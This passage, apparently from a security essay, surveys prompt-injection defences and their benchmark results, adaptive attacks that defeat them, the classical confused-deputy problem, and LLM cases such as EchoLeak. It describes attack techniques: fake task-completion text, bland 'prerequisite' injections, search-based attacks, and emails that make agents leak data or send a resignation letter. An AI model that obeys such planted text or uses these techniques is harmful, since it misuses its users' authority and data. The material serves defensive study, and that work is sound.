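Two more elaborate detectors test how the text affects a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel gives a model the incoming text along with an instruction to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't return the key, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead, and Data Sentinel flags the text. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text probably caused it, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

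### Training a model to rank its sources

OpenAI trained the model itself to give different sources different authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's system message highest, followed by the user's message and then the output of tools. The model should still follow instructions in a lower message if they agree with the higher ones. For example, a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a user asks it to, but it should not obey an order to sell a car for one dollar.

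The researchers generated separate training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels and rewarded the answer that satisfied all of them. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the lower-level message. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as conflicting.

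GPT-3.5 Turbo became much more resistant to attacks after this training, by up to 63% on one test. It also resisted injections through tools that the training examples hadn't covered. But it refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected that strong attacks would still succeed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking by using five levels and penalising the model more for more serious violations.

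The rule for tool output suits an agent that looks up basketball scores, because the agent has no reason to follow instructions from a web page. But the shop's assistant gets its work from emails, and it can't use a ranking of sources to decide which of two customers deserves a refund.

### Structured queries

StruQ, short for structured queries, is the approach that most closely resembles the parameterised query. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare prompt injection to an old payphone flaw. Telephone exchanges used a 2,600 Hz tone on the voice line to signal that a caller had hung up, and people could make free calls by producing the same tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box. The telephone companies later moved the signals to a separate channel. Chen and colleagues aimed to do the same for language models by giving the developer's prompt and the data separate inputs.

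StruQ has two parts. The first is ordinary software that joins the instructions and the data using reserved tokens and deletes any copy of those tokens from the data. It repeats the deletion until no copies remain, because an attacker can hide one copy inside another, so that removing the inner copy joins the two halves of the outer one. This part corresponds well to binding a value in SQL.

The second part is a specially trained model. Half of the training examples were ordinary. In the other half, whenever an example included data, the researchers added a stray instruction to the data and trained the model to answer only the real prompt. Some of these examples also contained a fake answer before the stray instruction, to imitate attackers who pretend the first task is finished and a new one has begun.

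That trick, with the correct separators, worked 96% of the time on an undefended Llama model with 7 billion parameters. It never worked against StruQ, and no other handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. Automated attacks did better. When a second language model kept rewriting the injection, the success rate was 97% on the undefended model and 9% against StruQ. An attack that uses the model's internal numbers to find a string of nonsense that works fell only from 97% to 58%. None of these attacks had to forge a reserved token, because the model sometimes followed injected instructions even though the software kept them in the data channel.

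### Training on good and bad answers

StruQ's training shows the model only the right answer. *SecAlign* (2024) adds the wrong one. Suppose the prompt asks for a recipe, and the data says "omelette" and then asks about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe and the bad answer is about yoga. Training minimises this quantity for each such pair:

```
loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(good|x) / π₀(good|x) )
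                   − log( π(bad|x) / π₀(bad|x) ) ] )
```

Here x is the prompt containing the injection, π is the probability that the model under training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one, compared with the original model. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, training with this loss reduced the success rate of the strongest attack in the paper to 8%.

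Meta SecAlign reports that applying the same recipe to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters cut its success at AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples mostly put the stray instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last rather than any instruction in the data. The two rules usually gave the same result in training, but in AgentDojo the last instruction was often the user's real request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, the model produced an empty answer. A database can't make this mistake because it isn't trained to find its placeholders.

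Meta SecAlign puts about half of the stray instructions at the start and uses the original model's own answers as examples. The retrained model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, more than before, though the researchers can't fully explain the rise and other models didn't show it. The benchmark's attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. When asked to rephrase imperative sentences without carrying them out, the model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before retraining. But the gibberish attack still worked in 47.1% of cases, and Chen and colleagues write that prompt injection "is not solved". They also assume that the application already knows which text to trust, and their method doesn't protect an agent that has to decide this for itself.

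### A separate embedding for data

Zverev and Kortukov's team moved the label into the model's architecture. In ASIDE, the software marks which tokens are data, and the model rotates each pair of numbers in those tokens' embeddings by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "refund" in an email therefore enters the model as different numbers from the same word in the shop's policy. The sender can't undo the rotation by changing the text, because the rotation depends on where the text came from.

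The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instructions that included no attacks. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of comparable models that used special separator tokens and an explanatory prompt. The average success rate of indirect injection fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and each test was a single exchange rather than an agent's working session.

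ASIDE weakens David C's premise that a language model has no distinction between instructions and data to enforce. A developer can build in that distinction, and ordinary software can reliably mark which text is which. But the model's later layers still have to learn how the rotation should affect the answer, and they got this wrong more than a quarter of the time on the harder set of attacks.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

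Most of the success rates so far come from attacks written before the test, but a real attacker can study the defence and try again. Fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to break twelve published defences in this way. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), reports attack success rates above 90% for most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

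All the team's attacks repeat a cycle of proposing texts, scoring how close each comes to working, and revising the best ones. The team ran this cycle in four ways. One used the model's internal gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. Another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. A third used a search program in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded them, with up to 800 queries per test. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

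Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time. The team tested the other ten on prompt injection. StruQ failed in every case they tried, usually because the attacking model wrote text that imitated a system prompt. Meta SecAlign went from a reported 2% on AgentDojo to 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacks redefined the task instead of openly replacing it, and they got past it every time. For seven defences that a developer can put around any model, the search program gave these results on AgentDojo:

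| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack → search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack → search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
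| PIGuard detector | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many of its ordinary tasks. The GPT-5 Mini figures are the most useful for a buyer. The fixed attack never succeeded against that model, with or without any of these defences, but the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would raise those rates further, which is plausible, but they didn't show it.

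Many of the winning texts were bland. They presented the attacker's step as something the agent had to do before finishing the user's task, such as logging a request or confirming a list. The planted refund notice works the same way. It's hard to see how a detector could block such texts without also blocking much normal office correspondence.

Between them, the human participants won every challenge they faced. On the 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Some defences in the competition seemed to make attacks more successful. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded when the model was defended by spotlighting, compared with 28.8% when it had no defence. That difference may mean little, since participants varied in skill and put more effort into some challenges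 than others.

These rates may not apply to the shop. The search program could see how the agent responded to each attempt and, where there was a detector, the detector's confidence score. A stranger who emails the shop sees at most a reply, though a determined attacker could practice on a copy built with the same commercial model. Nasr and colleagues also describe a version of spotlighting that uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against, so datamarking and encoding may do better. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack would have failed on most of the chosen tasks. The study set out to show that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is not a good reason to trust a defense, and it provides strong evidence for that.

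### Low rates and many attempts

Newer commercial models do very well on fixed tests. In the revised version of the Meta SecAlign paper, AgentDojo's attacks succeed 0.2% of the time against GPT-5, which is one or two of the benchmark's several hundred cases, and 2.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. But the paper also reports results on harmless stray instructions that Zverev and Abdelnabi's team devised as probes, with some tricks added to make them more persuasive. GPT-5 followed 52.6% of them and Gemini 3 Pro followed 74.6%, even though they arrived as tool output. The two models seem to have become better at recognising harmful actions than at separating data from instructions. Recognising harm is useful, but it helps less when the attacker asks for something the agent does every day, like a refund.

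The 720 failed attempts on Claude Code in the test Anthropic commissioned are evidence about the whole product, including its automatic check, and not just the model. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.42% of such attempts work.

A rate of that size sounds negligible, but attackers can repeat themselves. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

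```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

Suppose p is 0.5%. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the probability of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts, passes one half at the 139th, and reaches about 99.3% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) after 1,000. In the competition's challenge that repeated the user's request after the outside text, only 0.2% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked, but so many people tried that at least one succeeded.

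The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in real attacks they rarely are. An attacker who learns from each failure can do far better than the formula predicts. The fixed attack never worked against undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search program's successful attacks on it typically took 58 queries.

Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than the formula implies, because failures cluster. The search program usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. A single published average of 0.5% doesn't show whether each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success on every task, or whether attempts always succeed on one task in 200 and never on the rest. In the second case, 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen task would have a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of the 99% the formula gives.

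If one email goes to 1,000 shops that all use the same model with similar prompts, the results are also correlated. At 0.5% the expected number of victims is still five, but most such emails may fool nobody while an occasional one fools hundreds of shops. A shop can limit the attempts against itself. If it blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails, the formula gives that sender about a 5% chance of success before needing a new address.

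## The confused deputy in classical computer security

When customer 17 looks up another customer's order by its number, the website uses its permission to read every order on behalf of someone who doesn't have that permission. The standard example of this kind of misuse dates from the 1970s and involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run.

### The compiler and the billing file

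Norm Hardy worked for Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He published the story in *The Confused Deputy* in October 1988, about eleven years after the event. He calls it "nearly true" and says he changed inessential details.

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

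SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user found out the name. (Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm.) The billing records were lost in four steps:

1. The user ran the compiler and named (SYSX)BILL as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
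4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them all. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, because some users may have legitimate access to files there. Banning the name BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban whenever Tymshare added one.

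The debugging code was correct when its programmer wrote it. It became wrong when Hardy's team gave the compiler the licence for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, they would have had to review every place where the compiler wrote a file.

### Deputies, principals and ambient authority

Much of the vocabulary for describing this accident comes from *Capability Myths Demolished* by Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003):

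- Authority is the ability to access a resource, such as a file.
- A principal is a party to which a system assigns authority. In most systems this means a user account.
- Designation means indicating which resource is wanted, for example by giving a file name.
- A deputy is a program that manages authority from more than one source. It is confused when someone manipulates it into using that authority inappropriately.
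- Ambient authority is authority that a program exercises without selecting it.

Miller and colleagues compare ambient authority to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. A Unix program opens files this way. It gives a file name but does not choose which credentials to use, and the request succeeds or fails.

Hardy's compiler had authority from the user who ran it and from the licence. It was meant to use the user's authority for the debugging output and the licence for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to which file. The operating system therefore applied the licence's authority to the file the user had named.

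The fault was in the permission check, which tested whether the compiler could write to the file but not whether the user could. There was no parsing error, because "(SYSX)BILL" was a well-formed file name in a place meant for a file name, and no part of it ran as a command. Su and Wassermann's grammar check, which catches SQL injection, would therefore have accepted it.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its task requires. The licence violated this principle because it let the compiler write to every file in SYSX when the compiler needed to write to only one. A licence for STAT alone would have saved the billing records, but the user could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics. Least privilege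 reduces the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy still needs some authority to do its job, and an attacker can exploit that authority.

The other principle, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every resource. Tymshare's operating system checked the request for BILL and allowed it. Without complete mediation, an attacker can bypass the check, but the check must also consider on whose behalf a program makes the request.

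### Hardy's remedy

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could now ask to open a file on the authority of the user who had run it, and a request to open BILL that way would fail. But some programs needed more than two hats, and programs also had kinds of authority unrelated to files.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In a capability system, the compiler starts with a capability for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output hands over a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses the first for statistics and the second for debugging, and it never handles a file name.

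A user who has no right to write to BILL or STAT has no capability for either file and so can't hand one to the compiler. The compiler doesn't have to check anything, because a user can no longer point to a file without also supplying the authority to write to it.

This works only if users can't make capabilities themselves. In most such systems the kernel, the core of the operating system, stores capabilities separately from ordinary data, so a user can't create one by typing the right characters. The deputy must also keep track of what each capability is for. Miller and colleagues point out that a program holding several capabilities can still be confused if it tries each one until one works.

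Hardy later built KeyKOS, an operating system based entirely on capabilities. He reports that capability-based systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with conventional permissions, but he was then senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, and was describing his own company's product.

### Forged requests in a browser

Suppose an employee has logged in to the shop's refund page. The browser holds a cookie for the session and attaches it to the requests it sends to the shop's site. In another tab, the employee opens an attacker's page. The page contains a hidden refund form, already filled in with the attacker's account, and a script that submits the form to the shop. The browser adds the cookie, and the shop's server receives what appears to be a refund request from a logged-in employee. This attack is called cross-site request forgery.

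Waterken, a project for capability-based web software, compares browsers with Hardy's compiler. A browser holds the user's passwords and acts both for the user and for every site whose pages it displays. The requests it sends don't show whether the user or a site initiated them.

The usual fix is an anti-forgery token. When the shop's server sends the refund page, it puts a long random value in the form and stores it for that session. It accepts a refund request only if it includes that value. The attacker's page can make the browser send the cookie, but browsers don't let one site read another site's pages, so the attacker can't learn the token.

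The token proves that the request came from the shop's own form, but not that the employee wanted the refund. In clickjacking, the attacker's page loads the real form in an invisible frame and positions its button over something the employee is likely to click. The resulting request includes a valid token. To prevent this, websites also need to forbid other sites from displaying their pages in frames.

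### Roles in cloud accounts

Companies that rent computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS) often hire outsiders to look after their accounts. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a fictional firm, Example Corp, that monitors many customers' accounts to help them reduce costs. Each customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions that somebody else can take on, and attaches a trust policy that allows Example Corp to take it on.

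A second customer of Example Corp might learn the name of the first customer's role. A post on AWS Community explains that the second customer can then ask Example Corp to use that role as if it were their own. Example Corp requests the role, AWS finds that the trust policy permits Example Corp, and the second customer receives the first customer's data.

The fix is an external identifier. Example Corp assigns a different one to each customer and includes it whenever it requests a role for that customer. The first customer adds a condition to its role's trust policy that requests must include its identifier. If the second customer then submits the name of that role, Example Corp's request carries the second customer's identifier, so AWS refuses it.

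The identifiers must be unique but needn't be secret, as Panther's *Security without AWS External ID* notes. They work because Example Corp is honest and attaches the right one. If Example Corp let customers choose their identifiers, the second customer could enter the first customer's. The external identifier extends Hardy's idea of hats, with one hat per customer. According to AWS's *SEC03-BP09 Share resources securely with a third party* (2023), the trust policy can require the caller to assert the circumstances in which it is acting.

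Some of AWS's own services use another method. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) explains that EC2 and Lambda, which run customers' programs, require that the role belong to the customer's account and that the customer have permission to pass it on. The customer's right to do so is checked when they name the role, but this method doesn't work for legitimate access across accounts.

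A fix that depends on the deputy's cooperation is easy to get wrong. The security firm Praetorian examined 90 vendors that connect to customers' AWS accounts and found that 37% had not implemented the external identifier correctly, according to FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access*. The survey is some years old, and the vendors may have improved since. AWS advises such vendors to test each role by requesting it without the correct identifier, and not to store the role's name if that request succeeds.

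### An authorisation proxy in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language-model applications to outside tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy in the software that handles logins. A proxy server stands between many applications and one outside service, for example a calendar. The proxy is vulnerable if all of these conditions hold:

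- The proxy uses a single fixed identity with the calendar service, whichever application is asking.
- Applications can register themselves with the proxy.
- After the user first approves the proxy, the calendar service leaves a cookie in the user's browser and skips the approval screen from then on.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each application.

The attacker registers an application whose return address is on the attacker's server, and sends a link to a user who has already approved the proxy. When the user clicks, the calendar service finds the cookie and doesn't ask for approval. The proxy's authorisation code goes to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for an access token and can use the calendar as that user.

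The attack does not require any of the applications to contain a language model, so the document uses "confused deputy" in its classical sense. The protocol's maintainers deprecated this kind of self-registration in the version dated 28 July 2026, but proxies that still support it remain vulnerable.

The document requires the proxy to keep a list of the applications each user has approved and to check it before contacting the calendar service. If an application isn't on the list, the proxy must show a page with the application's name, the access it requests and its return address. Once the user approves, the proxy stores a random value that it will accept only once and only for a short time, such as ten minutes. It rejects any login that returns without that value. If the proxy stored the value before the user approved, an attacker could craft a request that bypassed the approval page.

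### Proof of whose authority a request uses

The deputies in these cases had the access they were supposed to have, and the systems behind them did check permissions. The fixes add information to the request:

| Deputy | What the attacker supplies | Authority that passes the check | What the fix adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | The name of the billing file | The compiler's licence | A capability that the user must already hold |
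| Browser | A filled-in refund form | The employee's cookie | A random value from the shop's own page |
| Example Corp | The name of another customer's role | Example Corp's place in the trust policy | The identifier of the customer who asked |
| MCP proxy | A newly registered application | The user's earlier approval of the proxy | Evidence that the user approved this application |

With this addition, each request carries proof of whose authority it uses. An attacker can't forge a capability or guess a good token, but the external identifier is only as reliable as the company that sends it.

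MITRE's *CWE-441* defines the weakness as a product forwarding a request to an outside party without sufficiently preserving the request's original source, so that the product itself appears to be the source. MITRE's example is a computer chip on which a microcontroller runs untrusted code. The chip blocks the microcontroller from reading certain secret registers, but the microcontroller can request the secrets through another component, which copies data between memory areas. That component makes the request under its own identity, so the chip allows it. The remedy is for the component to forward the microcontroller's identity, so that the chip refuses the request.

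MITRE adds that most attacks, including SQL injection, could count as confused-deputy attacks. A database-backed website already has permission to run queries, and the attacker gets it to run an unexpected one. So a flaw can be both a code injection and a confused deputy, and identifying the deputy doesn't determine which fix will work. Developers can fix SQL injection by repairing the query without changing the website's permissions, but Hardy's compiler had no malformed query to repair.

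### Whether access lists can do the same

Most operating systems control access by giving each file a list of the principals who may use it and what each may do. Many specialists regarded these lists as equivalent to capabilities. In a table with a row for each principal and a column for each file, an access list is a column and a principal's set of capabilities is a row, so both seem to record the same facts.

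Miller and colleagues call this a myth. An access list is attached to a file and refers to users, so a program needs something else, such as a file name, to indicate which file it wants. Because the file name and the permission reach the system separately, a deputy can end up using one party's permission on a file that another party named. A capability keeps the two together, which they argue no access-list system can do.

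They also answer two common objections to capabilities. One is that a holder can pass a capability to anyone, but in most real systems a program can pass one only to programs it already has access to. The other is that nobody can take a capability back, but an owner can hand out a reference to a small forwarding program and later switch the forwarder off, a method that dates from 1974.

On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter praised *Capability Myths Demolished* but said that it "cheats a bit", because it answers complaints about capabilities by pointing to extensions of the basic model. In a reply with the same title, Frantz (2015) conceded only an "overtone of annoyance". Leichter's complaint is partly justified, since Miller and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shortcomings they list are true of access lists "in practice" and not by necessity, but it doesn't affect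 their argument about names and permissions.

*ACLs Don't* (2009), a report from HP Laboratories, claims that access lists can't make correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. It attributes both request forgery and clickjacking to this loss. AWS's trust policy is an access list that does make correct decisions with four principals (AWS, Example Corp and two customers), but only after Example Corp restores the missing information by supplying the external identifier.

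MCP servers may give an application a handle, such as a shopping cart number, to send back with later requests. The security document forbids servers from treating possession of the handle as authentication, because an attacker might steal or guess it, and advises them to tie each handle to a user. Such a handle is an ordinary string of characters, without the protection that a kernel gives a capability.

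The most careful examination of the question is *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* by Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016). They proved, for a small programming language, that the two mechanisms are not equivalent. They also gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free of confused-deputy attacks. Take any memory location r that the attacker wants to change. After every possible run, at least one of these conditions must hold:

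- the final value of r would have been the same whatever code the attacker had supplied;
- the attacker could have written that value to r directly, with their own authority.

Hardy's compiler fails both conditions for the billing file, and capabilities repair it. But Rajani and colleagues found attacks that capabilities don't stop. Suppose the attacker may write to location a but not to r, and a deputy with its own capability for r runs one of these lines:

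```
r := a
if a then r := 41 else r := 42
```

In the first line, the attacker decides what the deputy writes, which the researchers use to model SQL injection through a web server. In the second, the attacker decides which of two values the deputy writes. The attacker never has to name r, because the deputy's code already does. Miller and colleagues had claimed only that capabilities prevent attacks in which someone names a resource they are not allowed to use, and had warned that other deputies could still be confused, so the result falls outside their claim and does not refute it.

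Capabilities alone would stop every attack in this language only if trusted code never held a reference to anything the attacker wanted to change but couldn't change directly. Rajani and colleagues consider that useless for almost all practical purposes. Their alternative adds labels to ordinary access checks. The system labels every value with the least trusted source that could have influenced it, including through a decision such as the "if" above, and refuses to write a value with a low-trust label to a protected location. They prove that this prevents all confused-deputy attacks in their language, though it adds work while the program runs. A version that does less of this work ignores the influence of decisions and so requires restrictions on the program.

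Even full tracking needs exceptions. In their version of the compiler story, the bill depends on the source code the user submits, so the user is supposed to influence the billing file. The programmer has to mark the write to that file as endorsed, which exempts it from the definition, and ensure by other means that it records only legitimate amounts. The shop would need the same exemption for refunds that customers request by email.

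## The language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy

In the example of the shop's mailbox, the deputy from Hardy's story is the assistant, meaning the model and the software that runs its tool calls. It has the shop's permission to read orders and pay refunds. The sender of the planted notice has no such permission, but the notice leads the assistant to misuse its own by requesting a refund to a stranger's account. The payment software confirms that the assistant may pay refunds and sends the money.

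The email's sender has more influence than Hardy's user had. That user supplied only a file name, and the compiler's code determined what to write there. The sender supplies both the account number and the reason to make a payment, and so also influences the decision to pay. Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities alone do not stop attacks of this kind.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

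Researchers have documented the same roles in a commercial product. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Outlook, Teams and the Office programs that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could extract a company's data through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe what each party could and could not do, which is enough to fill in the roles:

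| Role | Shop's mailbox | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The mailbox assistant | Copilot |
| Authority it holds | To read orders and pay refunds | To read the employee's emails and any file the employee can open |
| Party without that authority | The sender of the planted notice | An outsider who can email the company but cannot query Copilot |
| Misused request | A refund to a stranger's account | Retrieval of internal data, and an answer that passes it to the outsider |

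The employee made no mistake and only asked Copilot an ordinary work question some time after the email arrived. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the email's instructions. Its answer made the employee's software send confidential details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. Copilot opened only files the employee was allowed to open, so each file access would have passed a permission check.

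Aim Security called this an "LLM scope violation", and Reddy and Gujral call it privilege escalation. In confused-deputy terms, Copilot's permissions never changed, but the outsider was able to use the employee's permissions through it. The last step also involved another deputy, a Microsoft service that would itself fetch an outside address. Copilot's security policy blocked contact with unknown websites but allowed requests to this service. The service is ordinary software, so it can be fixed in the usual ways.

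Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published its findings, and reported no known attacks on customers. EchoLeak reached private company data in a widely used office product without the victim doing anything unusual. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from a production system, but that is too strong for a controlled demonstration, and Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat two years earlier.

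A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from a connected Gmail inbox. The researchers reported success in every repeated test. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on an employee's computer could have missed the theft.

### The NCSC's argument, premise by premise

Willison used the term "confused deputy" before David C did. In April 2023, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) applied it to what he considered the most dangerous form of prompt injection. In this form, planted text gets an assistant to use its tools, for example to delete all of its user's emails. Willison treated data theft as a separate category. EchoLeak would belong in that category, although it is just as much a misuse of someone else's authority.

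What David C added was the word "inherently". He writes that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas the risk from a language model "can't be mitigated". He does not spell out the reasoning in between, but it seems to be this:

1. The application acts with the authority of its operator or user.
2. Text written by other people can steer the model.
3. The model cannot reliably tell whose request it is serving.
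4. The classical remedies depend on knowing whose request it is.
5. So developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

The first premise is true of the shop's assistant and of Copilot only because their developers chose to grant them that authority. An assistant that could only draft replies would have no power over refunds for anyone to misuse. David C accepts this, and tells designers to assume that an attacker using prompt injection could do whatever they could do with direct access to the model's tools.

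The success of adaptive attacks on a dozen published defences supports the second premise. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that Willison discussed in June 2026, provides some evidence for the third. The researchers found that models identify the source of text more by its style than by its role label. Text that imitated a model's private reasoning could override the model's training, even when it arrived in a user's message. When the researchers reworded the text so that it no longer sounded like the model's reasoning, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

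The software around the model has some information that the model lacks, such as which email each passage came from. But it usually can't determine which passage led to a particular tool call, because the model computes the call from everything in its input. If the shop's assistant reads ten emails and then pays a refund, the call doesn't show whose email prompted it. If the assistant handles each email in a fresh session, the software can at least rule out other customers' emails.

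Knowing which party a request came from isn't enough either. In June 2026 Willison wrote about hackers who took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link a new email address to them. The requests could only have come from the person in the chat, but the chatbot could recover accounts and nothing adequately checked whether that person owned the account in question. Willison thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection, but it is as clear an example of a confused deputy as Hardy's compiler. The same attack could have worked even if the chatbot's model never mistook data for instructions.

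The fourth premise is the weakest. It holds for "switching hats" and for AWS's external identifier, since the deputy must specify whom it is acting for. It doesn't hold for capabilities, which the requester supplies with the request, or for checks that don't depend on the deputy's judgement. Suppose the shop's payment software sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and only if the order belongs to the customer whose email the assistant is handling. If the software gets the customer's identity from a login or a verified address, and not from the model, the planted notice fails even if the model follows it.

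Even if the risk "cannot be mitigated" in the model, it may still be possible to prevent a particular harm that the system could do. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore a planted instruction, but a developer can use safeguards outside the model to guarantee that the instruction won't send a refund to a stranger's card. David C himself recommends safeguards of this kind. Microsoft likewise closed EchoLeak without making Copilot immune to instructions in emails.

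Such a check doesn't stop a real customer from falsely claiming that a lamp arrived broken and hiding a passage in the complaint that makes the assistant more likely to believe it. The refund then goes to the right card for a real order. The shop can cap the refund or ask for a photograph, but as long as the assistant judges complaints, it will accept some false ones.

### How much "inherently" claims

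David C bases the word "inherently" on his next-token argument, which describes only current architectures, and he introduces it with "I'd argue". ASIDE has already changed part of the usual design, though with imperfect results.

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but a paragraph later says that science doesn't know how much of the problem is inherent and how much comes from the way developers train models. The second statement is easier to defend, because some of the traits involved, such as overconfidence and eagerness to please, result from training that a developer could change.

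A better reason to expect such deputies to stay confusable is that even a model that never mistook an email for an order would have to decide which of the email's claims to believe. A human clerk who knows that customers can't give orders might still believe a false notice that the manager had approved a refund, and pay it. On this view, the weakness comes from asking a deputy to act on what strangers tell it, so a new architecture would not remove it. But businesses have the same weakness with human clerks, and have long managed it by limiting what each clerk can do alone.

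### Instructions that the agent should follow

Treating only the user's words as authoritative and everything else as data is too strict, as one of Willison's examples from 2023 shows. A user asks the assistant, "update my TODO list with action items from that latest email from Julia". The action items are Julia's instructions, and the assistant has to take them from her email to do what the user wants.

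The user has given Julia limited authority, which lets one email add items to a list. If the email also contains an instruction to delete every message in the inbox, the assistant may perhaps add that as an item, but it shouldn't carry it out. The same email is therefore trusted for one purpose and not for another, and a label that records only its source can't capture the difference. A check must consider who wrote the text, what the user asked for, and which action the assistant proposes.

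Users often don't specify the limits of what the agent may do. "Do what this email asks" could cover a calendar entry or a bank transfer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, advises users against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because such broad requests make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. A narrower request makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. In the post's main example, the user asks only for an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email during the task and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

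When a request is that specific, ordinary software can enforce its limits, since writing an out-of-office reply never requires emailing the chief executive. If the user instead asks for "whatever action is needed", the model has to interpret how much authority the user gave it, with the attacker's text in its input.

### Attacks that exceed no permission

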